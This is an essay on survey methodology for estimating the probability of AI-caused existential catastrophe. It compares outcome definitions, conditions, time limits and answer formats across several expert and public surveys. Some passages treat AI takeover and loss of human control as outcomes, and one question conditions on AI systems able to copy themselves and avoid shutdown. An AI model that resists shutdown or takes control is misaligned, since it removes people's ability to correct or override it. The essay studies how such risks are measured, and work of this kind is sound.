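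This definition is precise, but it leaves out disempowerment. In a future where people are prosperous but have lost control, output would be far above $1 trillion and the population far above a million, so the outcome wouldn't count, even for a respondent who considers it the main danger. In Messick's terms, the measure is too narrow for the construct if anyone describes the result as the probability of existential catastrophe in general. The thresholds are observable in principle, but nobody can wait a million years to see whether a collapse was permanent. A respondent has to combine a forecast about this century with a guess about the very distant future, and if the answer is low, readers can't tell which of the two made it low.

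The two groups came much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. At least part of the gap closed because of the longer period, since the skeptics spread their probability far more evenly over the thousand years. The result therefore doesn't show that the groups had disagreed only about definitions.

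### Losing the value of the future

A survey designer can also define the outcome by how much value would be lost. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

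This wording comes closest to what philosophers mean by existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. One problem is that humanity will inevitably go extinct, so extinction as such can't be what makes an event a catastrophe. Defining the outcome by lost value avoids this problem and also covers futures in which people survive but lose nearly everything worth having.

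Respondents have to supply their own standard of value and their own idea of the best future that was available. One of Bensinger's respondents called the wording confusing because it could describe either a world in ruins or a wonderful world that might have been even better, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between the two readings. Another, who answered 50% to the second question, pointed out that people might need advanced AI to reach anything near the best possible future, so a world that never built it would also count. This respondent would have answered about 15% on the narrower reading that seemed most plausible, so the ambiguous wording alone accounts for a roughly threefold difference.

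"Drastically" also needs a numerical threshold. In the discussion that followed, Bensinger said that losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* did much to popularize the term "existential catastrophe", reserves it for cases in which very little of that potential remains. Bensinger had left the threshold open because he thought many AI catastrophes would destroy nearly all of the future's value, so it would hardly matter whether the line was at 50% or 80%. Leaving it open is reasonable only for respondents who expect AI to turn out either wonderfully or terribly. Researchers could use a survey to find out whether people expect that, and someone who expects a mediocre future can't answer without knowing the threshold. Bensinger later agreed that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

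Four imaginary futures show how much these definitions differ. In each, AI causes the events, which begin before any deadline in the question.

| Definition | Rich, healthy humanity permanently without control | A fifth of humanity dies in a year and the rest recover | All but 4,000 people die in a year, and their descendants repopulate the Earth | All but 500,000 people die in a year, and the population never recovers |
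|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: extinction or similar disempowerment | Depends on the reader | No | No | Probably |
| XPT: extinction | No | No | Yes | No |
| XPT: catastrophe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: existential catastrophe | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bensinger: drastic loss of value | Depends on the reader | Probably not | Depends on the reader | Probably |

No two rows are the same. The definitions based on numbers are unambiguous, but they exclude the first future. The other two can include it, depending on how each reader interprets them.

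### Separate, nested outcomes

A designer can get most of the advantages of both by asking about several outcomes, each of which contains the one before. Every respondent should answer all of them. In this version, the cause and the deadline still have to be added:

1. **Extinction.** Fewer than 5,000 living humans remain, on Earth or elsewhere. Frozen bodies and digital copies of people do not count as living humans.
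2. **Extinction or collapse.** Either outcome 1 happens, or the human population falls by more than 90% within ten years and stays below that level for at least 100 years.
3. **Extinction, collapse or loss of control.** Either outcome 2 happens, or AI systems make the final decisions about laws, armed force and the use of most resources for at least 100 years, and no government or other group of people is able to overrule them or switch them off.

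The third outcome needs examples of what counts and what doesn't. A permanent loss of human control counts even if people are rich and content, and even if they gave up control willingly. Letting AI systems make decisions doesn't count if people can still take the power back, and neither does a dictator ruling through AI systems that obey orders. Survey designers who want to know about AI-enabled dictatorship should ask about it separately, because it calls for different precautions.

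These choices are debatable, and another designer might prefer a threshold of 50% to one of 90%. Stating the threshold matters more than which one is chosen, because readers can then see what the estimate refers to. Loss of control is still harder to observe than deaths, since people might never try to switch the systems off and so never learn whether they could. The designer can say that a panel of independent judges would decide whether control had been lost, which at least tells respondents that the answer doesn't depend on their own view of what is good.

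The 100-year periods stand in for permanence, which nobody could ever confirm.

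## Stating the conditions, the cause and the time limit

An insurer who estimates a 20-year-old's accident risk from the records of similar drivers has to decide who counts as similar: all drivers, 20-year-olds, or 20-year-olds who drive mostly at night. Each group has a different accident rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem. A probability is always relative to some set of cases or circumstances, and the individual case doesn't determine which set to use.

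The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every leading interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem. This includes degrees of belief, even though respondents only have to say how confident they are. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on Hájek's argument and says that the real difficulty is knowing which objective considerations should constrain a person's confidence. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem becomes more manageable when someone makes many predictions at once, but that statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. That limit applies to surveys about AI catastrophe because humanity's future is an individual case.

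The conditions in a survey question about AI catastrophe are assumptions about the future. Taken literally, a question with no conditions covers every possible future, including those in which nobody builds advanced AI, but respondents may answer only for the future they picture. The main ESPAI question doesn't specify whether advanced AI arrives, whether regulation and safety work continue, what counts as AI "causing" the outcome, or by when the outcome has to happen.

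The popular term "p(doom)" has the same gaps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. It distinguishes this from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction *given* that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) defines p(doom) as a guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and sets no deadline. It lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Readers can't tell whether the two men agree without knowing the conditions behind each estimate.

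### Three answers from the same beliefs

Suppose a respondent thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100, and a 50% chance that it is strongly regulated if it arrives. They put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with strong regulation and 10% without it, and they think less advanced AI can't cause one.

| What the question assumes | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives, without strong regulation | Stated directly | 10% |
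| Advanced AI arrives | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% | 6% |
| Nothing | 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 0% | 4.8% |

If one survey reported 10% and another 4.8%, their results would appear to differ by a factor of about two, even if every respondent in both held exactly these beliefs.

Respondents with different views can also give the same answer. A second respondent thinks there is a 48% chance that advanced AI arrives and a 10% risk if it does, with or without regulation. This person's unconditional answer is also 4.8%. If strong regulation were guaranteed, the first respondent's risk would fall to 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%, while the second's would stay at 4.8%. An official deciding whether to regulate needs to know which of these views experts hold, and the answers to an unconditional question don't show this.

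The 1.6% also assumes that strong regulation is no more likely in dangerous futures than in safe ones. But governments might regulate strongly only after AI has done something frightening. Then the futures with regulation would include an unusually large share of the dangerous ones, and the 2% would understate how much regulation helps. So "How likely is catastrophe in futures where governments regulate?" can have a different answer from "How likely would catastrophe be if governments regulated, whatever else happened?"

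Rosenberg and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their study of skeptical and concerned forecasters. They asked for the risk of existential catastrophe if, by the end of 2030, evaluators found AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Some concerned participants gave a higher risk because this finding would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others gave a lower risk because it would mean evaluators were good at catching the danger. They all treated the condition as evidence about the world, as the question asked, but drew different conclusions from it.

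### Conditions that respondents overlook

Even well-informed people can leave regulation out of an estimate that is supposed to cover every possible future. The study took place in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release, when governments were starting to pay attention to AI. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited policy responses. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". Another halved an estimate of 60%, partly because growing public concern had made a slowdown more likely.

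The participant who went from 21% to 18% was correcting an omission, while the other two may have been responding to events. One case doesn't show how common such omissions are. But the concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project, and someone who spends 15 minutes on a whole questionnaire has much less chance to notice an omission. Omissions can bias answers in either direction. Forgetting about regulation would usually raise an estimate, but forgetting that countries might race one another to build AI would lower it.

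### What counts as AI causing the outcome

When a catastrophe doesn't come from loss of control, it can be hard to say whether AI caused it. Suppose a military AI system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, a president orders a nuclear strike on its advice, and the resulting war destroys civilization. Some respondents would say AI caused this, while others would blame the president or the nuclear weapons. The cause is also unclear if a terrorist group creates a plague with AI's help but might have managed it a few years later without AI.

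Researchers also draw these boundaries differently. Growiec and Prettner count it as an AI takeover if people voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI for the sake of efficiency. However, their analysis excludes accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the total risk from AI is greater than the risk they consider.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both of their groups about several causes separately, which shows how much the choice matters:

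| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group's median | Skeptical group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being | 2% | 4% |

The concerned group's median was 600 times the skeptics' median for extinction that AI causes on purpose, but only about 17 times for extinction that people cause with AI. A survey that asked only about misuse would make the groups look much closer. The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about the fall in well-being, but that question differed in outcome as well as cause.

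A question about catastrophes caused by AI also leaves out the catastrophes that AI prevents. A respondent could give a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and still think that AI lowers humanity's total risk of extinction, for example by helping to stop pandemics. Citing the 5% as the amount by which AI raises the total risk would therefore misreport the answer.

### Time limits

When AI Impacts added a 100-year limit to the ESPAI question, the median was 5%, the same as without a limit. This is surprising if the risk is spread evenly over time. Someone who expects a 5% risk in every century should expect a risk of about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) over a thousand years, and with no time limit the risk would approach 100%.

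One explanation for the similar answers is that respondents ignored the time limit and gave a small number in reaction to the idea of AI destroying humanity. Another is that they expect most of the risk to come early. If advanced AI arrives this century, people may either lose control of it soon afterward or learn to keep it safe for good. A respondent who believes this can coherently give almost the same answer to both questions. Respondents who saw no time limit may also have supplied one of their own, such as their children's lifetimes.

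We can't distinguish between these explanations from the medians, partly because so many people chose exactly 5%. But 47% of respondents answered 10% or more when there was no limit, compared with 41% when the limit was 100 years. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred, so at least some respondents probably took the limit into account. The mean was 16.2% without the limit and 14.4% with it, which would put about nine-tenths of the risk in the first 100 years. Respondents may believe that most of the risk comes early, but the same means could arise if most people ignored the limit and a few paid close attention to it.

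In the XPT, forecasters gave separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity rose from 0.35% to 5% to 12%, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.01% to 0.73% to 2.13%. These answers are clearly sensitive to time, but anyone who sees three dates together will realize that the numbers should go up, so the XPT doesn't show how people answer when they see only one.

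A better test would randomly assign respondents different time limits, such as 10 years, 30 years, 100 years or none. If respondents expect the danger to come with advanced AI in the middle of the century, the 10-year group should give a much lower probability than the 100-year group. If they ignore the limit, both groups should give about the same answer.

When researchers repeat a survey, a question with the deadline "by 2100" covers a shorter period each time, unlike one that asks about the next 100 years. A respondent whose outlook never changes should therefore slowly lower their answer for 2100 as safe years go by, and a reader could mistake this for growing optimism. Researchers should also specify what has to happen before the deadline. If AI takes irreversible control in 2095 and the last human dies in 2110, a respondent needs to know whether this counts as extinction by 2100.

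### Adding "unimpeded" to the question

Greg Kestin of Harvard University and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. They asked the main ESPAI question with an added condition about regulation: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention."

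Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The corresponding ESPAI figures were 5% and 16.2%. It is tempting to conclude that respondents think regulation would prevent most of the risk, but the rules of probability limit how much of the gap the added condition can explain:

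P(catastrophe) ≥ P(unimpeded) × P(catastrophe, given unimpeded)

Someone whose unconditional answer is 5% can coherently give a conditional answer of 50% only if they think unimpeded development has at most a 10% chance of happening. If they think it has a 50% chance, their conditional answer can't be higher than 10%. So the condition alone could explain a tenfold difference only if respondents were at least 90% sure that someone would intervene.

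Much of the gap probably comes from other differences between the surveys, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge:

- The Harvard respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.
- Few of them were AI researchers. About half worked outside academia, and 15% were retired.
- They chose from seven labeled ranges, while ESPAI respondents typed a number.
- More than two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys.

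The results therefore can't show how much the word "unimpeded" changed the answers. The organizers could have found out by showing the added sentence to a random half of the audience. The condition would still have been incomplete, because it rules out "external" intervention but doesn't specify a deadline, whether advanced AI arrives, or how much safety work the companies do themselves.

The comparison of answers before and after the talk is cleaner, because the same 89 people answered the same question both times. Twenty-nine moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and the mean rose to about 57%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. The added condition was in the question both times, so it can't explain these changes. But Kestin and Soares note that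 people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, so some may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs.

### The past cases people reason from

People also use "reference class" for the past cases from which they draw a probability. Earlier technologies are one candidate, and none of them has wiped out humanity. If an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next one. If you count 18 world-changing technologies, from farming to the internet, the result is 5%. If you count 998 important inventions, it is 0.1%. The formula doesn't determine which technologies to count, or whether advanced AI resembles any of them.

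People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, but the record would look the same however good such predictions were, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Failed predictions of lesser disasters, such as the mass famines that some experts expected in the 1970s, are better evidence that people exaggerate danger, because survivors could have recorded a correct prediction.

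Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups started from different past cases. The skeptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group noted that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose, so the comparison seems to have affected at least one estimate.

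The study also tested whether the groups disagreed because they were assuming different conditions. Their forecasts of whether advanced AI would arrive were too similar to explain the disagreement. The skeptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. If an existential catastrophe could come only from such AI, assuming its arrival would raise the skeptics' median risk from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%.

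Conditions about the near future didn't reduce disagreement much either. One of the most helpful questions was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer in 2030 would, on average, narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points. Expectations about the longer term mattered more, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics tended to consider a poor guide to the future.

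This is good evidence that better-specified questions won't remove all disagreement. It is weaker evidence that the choice of past cases causes the disagreement, because people who already think the risk is low may look for past cases that support their view. Rosenberg and colleagues also selected the 22 participants for their disagreement, so they were not typical experts. Researchers could test whether the choice of cases affects answers by randomly assigning participants to read different historical examples first.

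"Reference class" can mean the conditions a forecast assumes or the past cases used to make it. A survey designer should state the same conditions for everyone, because otherwise respondents are answering different questions. But respondents should be free to choose which past cases they find relevant, since that choice is part of the reasoning behind the belief the survey is meant to measure. The designer can ask which cases they used after they have given a number.

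### Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%"

Public statements about AI risk can be as ambiguous as survey questions. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X to a colleague who had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

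"It" is somewhat ambiguous. Hubinger may have meant that there is more than a 10% chance that within ten years AI *will* kill everyone, or that it will become *able* to. These probabilities can be very different. If AI has a 10% chance of becoming able to kill everyone, and a 20% chance of doing so if it is able to, the probability that it kills everyone is only 2%. The first reading is more natural, because "could" often means "might", and people rarely give odds on whether something might happen.

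News reports treated "could" differently. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) attached the percentage to "could", which Hubinger had used in a separate sentence. Read literally, the headline gives the odds that extinction is possible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) dropped the word and reported a better than one in ten chance of human extinction within a decade. That is probably what Hubinger meant, but it is more definite than the post.

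Maxwell added a condition by writing that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but didn't limit the estimate to futures without safeguards. Such a condition can make a large difference. In the worked example above, assuming that advanced AI arrives and isn't strongly regulated raised the answer from 4.8% to 10%.

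The post also doesn't say whether the estimate assumes that superintelligence will arrive within the decade. This matters if only superintelligence could kill everyone and it has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% includes futures without superintelligence, the risk in futures with it must be above 20%. If he was assuming it would arrive, the overall risk could be below 10%. The cause is also unclear. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) notes that Hubinger was worried about AI improving itself but didn't explain how AI would wipe people out.

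In other respects the statement is more precise than the main ESPAI question. "All humans" excludes disempowerment, and "within the next decade" sets a deadline. But ">10%" gives only a lower limit, so it fits estimates of both 11% and 60%.

Other people's warnings don't necessarily support the same number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His comment doesn't confirm a 10% chance of extinction, because people could survive a loss of control and "very near term" may mean much less than ten years. A reporter could have resolved most of the uncertainty about Hubinger's view by asking, "Do you mean there's more than a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by September 2036, whatever governments and companies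 do?"

### Putting the conditions into the question

A survey can state its conditions without becoming very long. For extinction, the designer could first explain that AI causes the outcome if it wouldn't have happened by the deadline had AI never advanced beyond today's systems. The explanation should add that misuse, war, accidents and loss of control all count. Respondents would then answer three questions:

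1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI systems will be able to do every economically valuable task better than people?
2. Suppose such systems exist by then. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100?
3. Now consider all possible futures, including those in which such systems never exist, and allow for whatever you expect governments, companies and safety researchers to do. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100?

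The third answer can't coherently be lower than the product of the first two. Someone who answers 80% and 10% to the first two questions should answer at least 8% to the third. If they answer 5%, the designer can have them shown the conflict and allowed to change any of the three answers. To find out how much respondents think regulation would help, the designer can ask the second question twice more, once assuming that governments impose a specific set of rules and once assuming that they don't.

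If there is room for only one question, it should be the third, since that is how most readers will understand "the chance that AI causes human extinction this century".

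## Percentages, odds and very small numbers

Most surveys on AI catastrophe ask for a percentage. An experiment on members of the public suggests that the choice of response format can change the answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates some of the tournament's questions, which they answered in percentages. Bridget Williams and the institute describe the group as largely from the UK and the US. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

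The institute then surveyed the same sample again using a different method. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

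The first figure fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000. The AI figure fell from 1 in 50 by a factor of 600,000, which reduces expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, from two-fifths in the first survey to half in the second. The public's answers may therefore be a better guide to how AI compares with other dangers than to how large any of the dangers is.

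### What the experiment leaves open

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them lowered the answers. A full experiment would have had four groups, and there are results for only two:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 5% | No result |
| **1 in X** | No result | 1 in 15 million |

In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about the missing results. One thought the examples had probably caused most of the difference. Another expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections. The first reader proposed a test in which one group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning,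 and another would see odds with mostly common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

The people in the follow-up were also answering for the second time. Some may have taken the new instructions as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

The medians also don't show how many people changed their answers. Suppose that 49 people out of 100 first answer 1%, two answer 5% and 49 answer 20%. The second time, everyone who answered 1% or 5% switches to 1 in 15 million, but the other 49 people still say 20%. The median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, while the mean only falls from 10.4% to 9.8%. The real answers may have looked quite different, and comparing each person's two answers would show how many people changed theirs.

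Having more information may not have made people's second set of answers better, because 1 in 15 million is hard to defend as an estimate of extinction from all causes. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it implies that humanity would last more than a billion years on average if the risk stayed constant. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78 years. That is more than a thousand times the public's figure, and it doesn't include nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, so their natural risk may well be lower, but probably few respondents had reasoned that humanity would last a billion years. This doesn't support the 5% answer either, and both answers could be badly wrong.

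### Would experts do the same?

The critic who expected people to answer differently in odds asked whether experts' high estimates of AI risk were just a product of the response scale. Many people may want to say that AI could conceivably cause extinction but almost certainly won't, and may express this as 2% or as 1 in 50,000 depending on whether they are asked for a percentage or for odds.

An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed that it would be smaller but said it could still be enormous. For example, if asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts'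 ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction would fall from 0.38% to 0.00038%, and the AI experts' from 3% to 0.0003%. Both estimates would then be very low, and the eightfold gap between the groups would disappear.

The employee's argument is plausible for people who spent months on a tournament, but it is less reassuring about the ESPAI, where many respondents did not claim to have their own views on the subject. Changes of format do affect AI researchers' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first ESPAI, some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 25 or 50 years, while others gave the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Both versions ask about the same underlying forecast, but the answers differed for every prediction question. Those differences were far smaller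 than a factor of a million, though, and they concerned dates rather than tiny probabilities.

Some tournament participants gave very small answers even in percentages. In one set of 161 extinction forecasts, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 13 below one in a billion. Some participants, mostly superforecasters, answered exactly 0. These answers don't rule out that the percentage scale pushed participants toward larger numbers, because the public could also type small percentages and its answers were still inconsistent. The public's median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The risk by 2100 includes the risk by 2030, so it can't be lower, yet the same sample later put it at 1 in 30 million, which is 300 times lower.

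### Grace's defense of the 5%

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace considers whether ESPAI respondents who say 5% mean a much smaller number. She thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem, because someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels they should enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. She accepts that many of the 0s and 1s may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with the true fractions would leave the median at 5% and barely change the mean.

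Research on rounding supports her. In a 2022 paper, the economists Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari examined answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Answers bunched at multiples of 5 and 10, but about half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. People who round this way would not turn a tiny number into 5%. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* likewise estimated that the most common answer among Americans would be about 1%, and that 13% would choose exactly 0.

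A person may also reach 5% without rounding up a tiny number, by starting with the word "unlikely" and looking for a number that conveys it. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean toward a lower risk, and then suggested about 15%. Her answer sounds more like a translation of "fairly low" than a considered estimate, though it may have been one.

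Grace also argues that if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean. This is a better defense than it may look. In the 2023 survey, 47 of every 100 respondents to the main question answered 10% or more. If they all meant what they typed, only four more in every 100 need to have typed 5 and meant it for the true median to be 5%. Nearly all the 5s would have to be misstatements for the median to be lower. But it could fall more easily if some of the 10s and 15s were also loose ways of saying "unlikely".

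She also argues that if examples of rare events led people to much lower estimates, those who had thought more about AI's effects should give lower numbers, since they would have come across such examples. They gave similar or slightly higher ones. This is weaker evidence, because people who find AI alarming are likely to think about it more, and people can think about AI for years without comparing its risk to that of a lightning strike. The XPT is somewhat more informative because it followed the same group over time. The AI experts' median for extinction fell from 6% to 3%, a far smaller drop than the public's, though they were not asked for odds.

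Finally, Grace notes that as far as she knows researchers have seen the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable. Both points are fair and are good reasons to repeat the experiment, but neither is a reason to think that experts would not show the effect. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet run the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

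### Why small probabilities are so unstable

The examples may have pulled people's answers toward them. The public's median of 1 in 15 million was close to the 1 in 10 million given for a newborn becoming president. When the institute later surveyed the public with the rarest examples removed, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that people may either be very bad at judging small probabilities or just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer ranks extinction at the bottom of the list, and the number they give depends on which examples the list includes.

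People also generally perceive "a 5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). If 1 in 1,000 likewise sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to sound unalarmed has to choose longer odds, such as 1 in a million. This would push the answers in the direction the institute saw. It seems unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000 by itself, but the research is on how people react to numbers they read, so it is weak evidence about the numbers they produce.

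Asking the question can change the judgment too. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris and the institute, 2023) says that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance of happening, but give them too much weight once asked about them. A researcher may go to work every day as if AI posed no danger to humanity, and then answer 5% because the survey made them imagine a catastrophe. It isn't obvious whether the behavior or the answer reflects the researcher's belief. No answer format can avoid this problem entirely, since every format involves asking the question.

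Errors near zero are also skewed upward. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which estimates of very unlikely events move toward the middle of the scale because there is little room below them. If your belief is 0.1%, you can overstate it by 10 percentage points but can't understate it by more than 0.1 points. Random careless errors therefore raise a group's mean estimate, but they affect the median much less if people are about equally likely to go too high or too low.

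An answer of 50% can be misleading for a different reason. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who give it are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which they use to mean that they have no idea. They found fewer such answers when people saw an explicit scale from 0% to 100% than when they had to supply a number themselves. Respondents to the ESPAI question have to supply one. If five of every 100 respondents typed 50 to mean "I don't know", leaving them out would lower the 2023 mean from 16.2% to about 14.4%. The problem could be worse in the survey at the Harvard event, where the median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range, which someone with no view might choose.

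### Comparing the answer formats

A **free percentage** is familiar and allows any answer, including 0 and 0.00001%, but few people think of using decimals. Instructions can define what some of the numbers mean. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% meant an event was as likely as not, and that 0% meant it would certainly never occur. That should discourage "fifty-fifty" answers. But the instructions don't help respondents choose between 5% and 0.005%, because they describe everything between 0% and 50% only as "more likely not to occur".

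Small probabilities are easier to write as **1 in X** than as percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* notes that expected frequencies, such as 3 in 100,000 people, may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Such comparisons are awkward because a larger X means a smaller risk. The format cannot express zero, so someone who would have typed 0% has to invent a very large number. It is also clumsy for likely events, because a respondent who thinks the probability is 60% would have to write "1 in 1.67".

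A **logarithmic scale** gives the same amount of space to each tenfold change. On an ordinary line 10 centimeters long, running from 0% to 100%, a probability of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimeter from the end, and nobody could mark it accurately. On a logarithmic line of the same length, running from 1 in 100 million to 100% in eight tenfold steps, 0.1% is more than six centimeters from the low end. But the middle of the logarithmic line is 1 in 10,000, so someone who has no idea and marks the middle will appear relaxed there, and worried on the ordinary line, where the middle is 50%.

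A compromise is to enlarge only the bottom of the scale. For medical surveys, Steven Woloshin and colleagues drew a magnifying glass over the stretch between 0% and 1%. Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer tested a similar idea in 2011, when they asked people about their chances of catching swine flu and dying from it. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people then answered 0%, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behavior. This is evidence that finer options can improve validity, but only for people whose first answer was already very low. It can't show whether someone who says 5% means 5%.

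**Bins**, or ranges to choose from, make a question quick to answer. They hide the difference between 4% and 6%, which few respondents could justify anyway, but they can also hide differences that matter, as the ESPAI's "very unlikely (<10%)" category would in a question about extinction. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), using data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, found that rounding forecasts into broad categories, like those behind words such as "likely", made them less accurate. This shows that forecasters can make finer distinctions on ordinary political questions, but not that they can tell 0.01% from 0.001%. Bins should be narrower near zero, with boundaries at, say, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

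Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed asking forecasters what death toll has a 50%, 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded, instead of asking for the probability of a fixed death toll. The survey designer supplies the tiny probabilities, so respondents don't have to invent them. But this only works for outcomes that can be measured in amounts, and disempowerment has no obvious unit. They also suggested breaking an unlikely event into a chain of more familiar steps. For example, three steps with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, each assuming the one before has happened, multiply to 0.01%, and the respondent never has to think about a number that small. But errors also multiply, so if all three estimates are half their correct values, the result is an eighth of its correct value.

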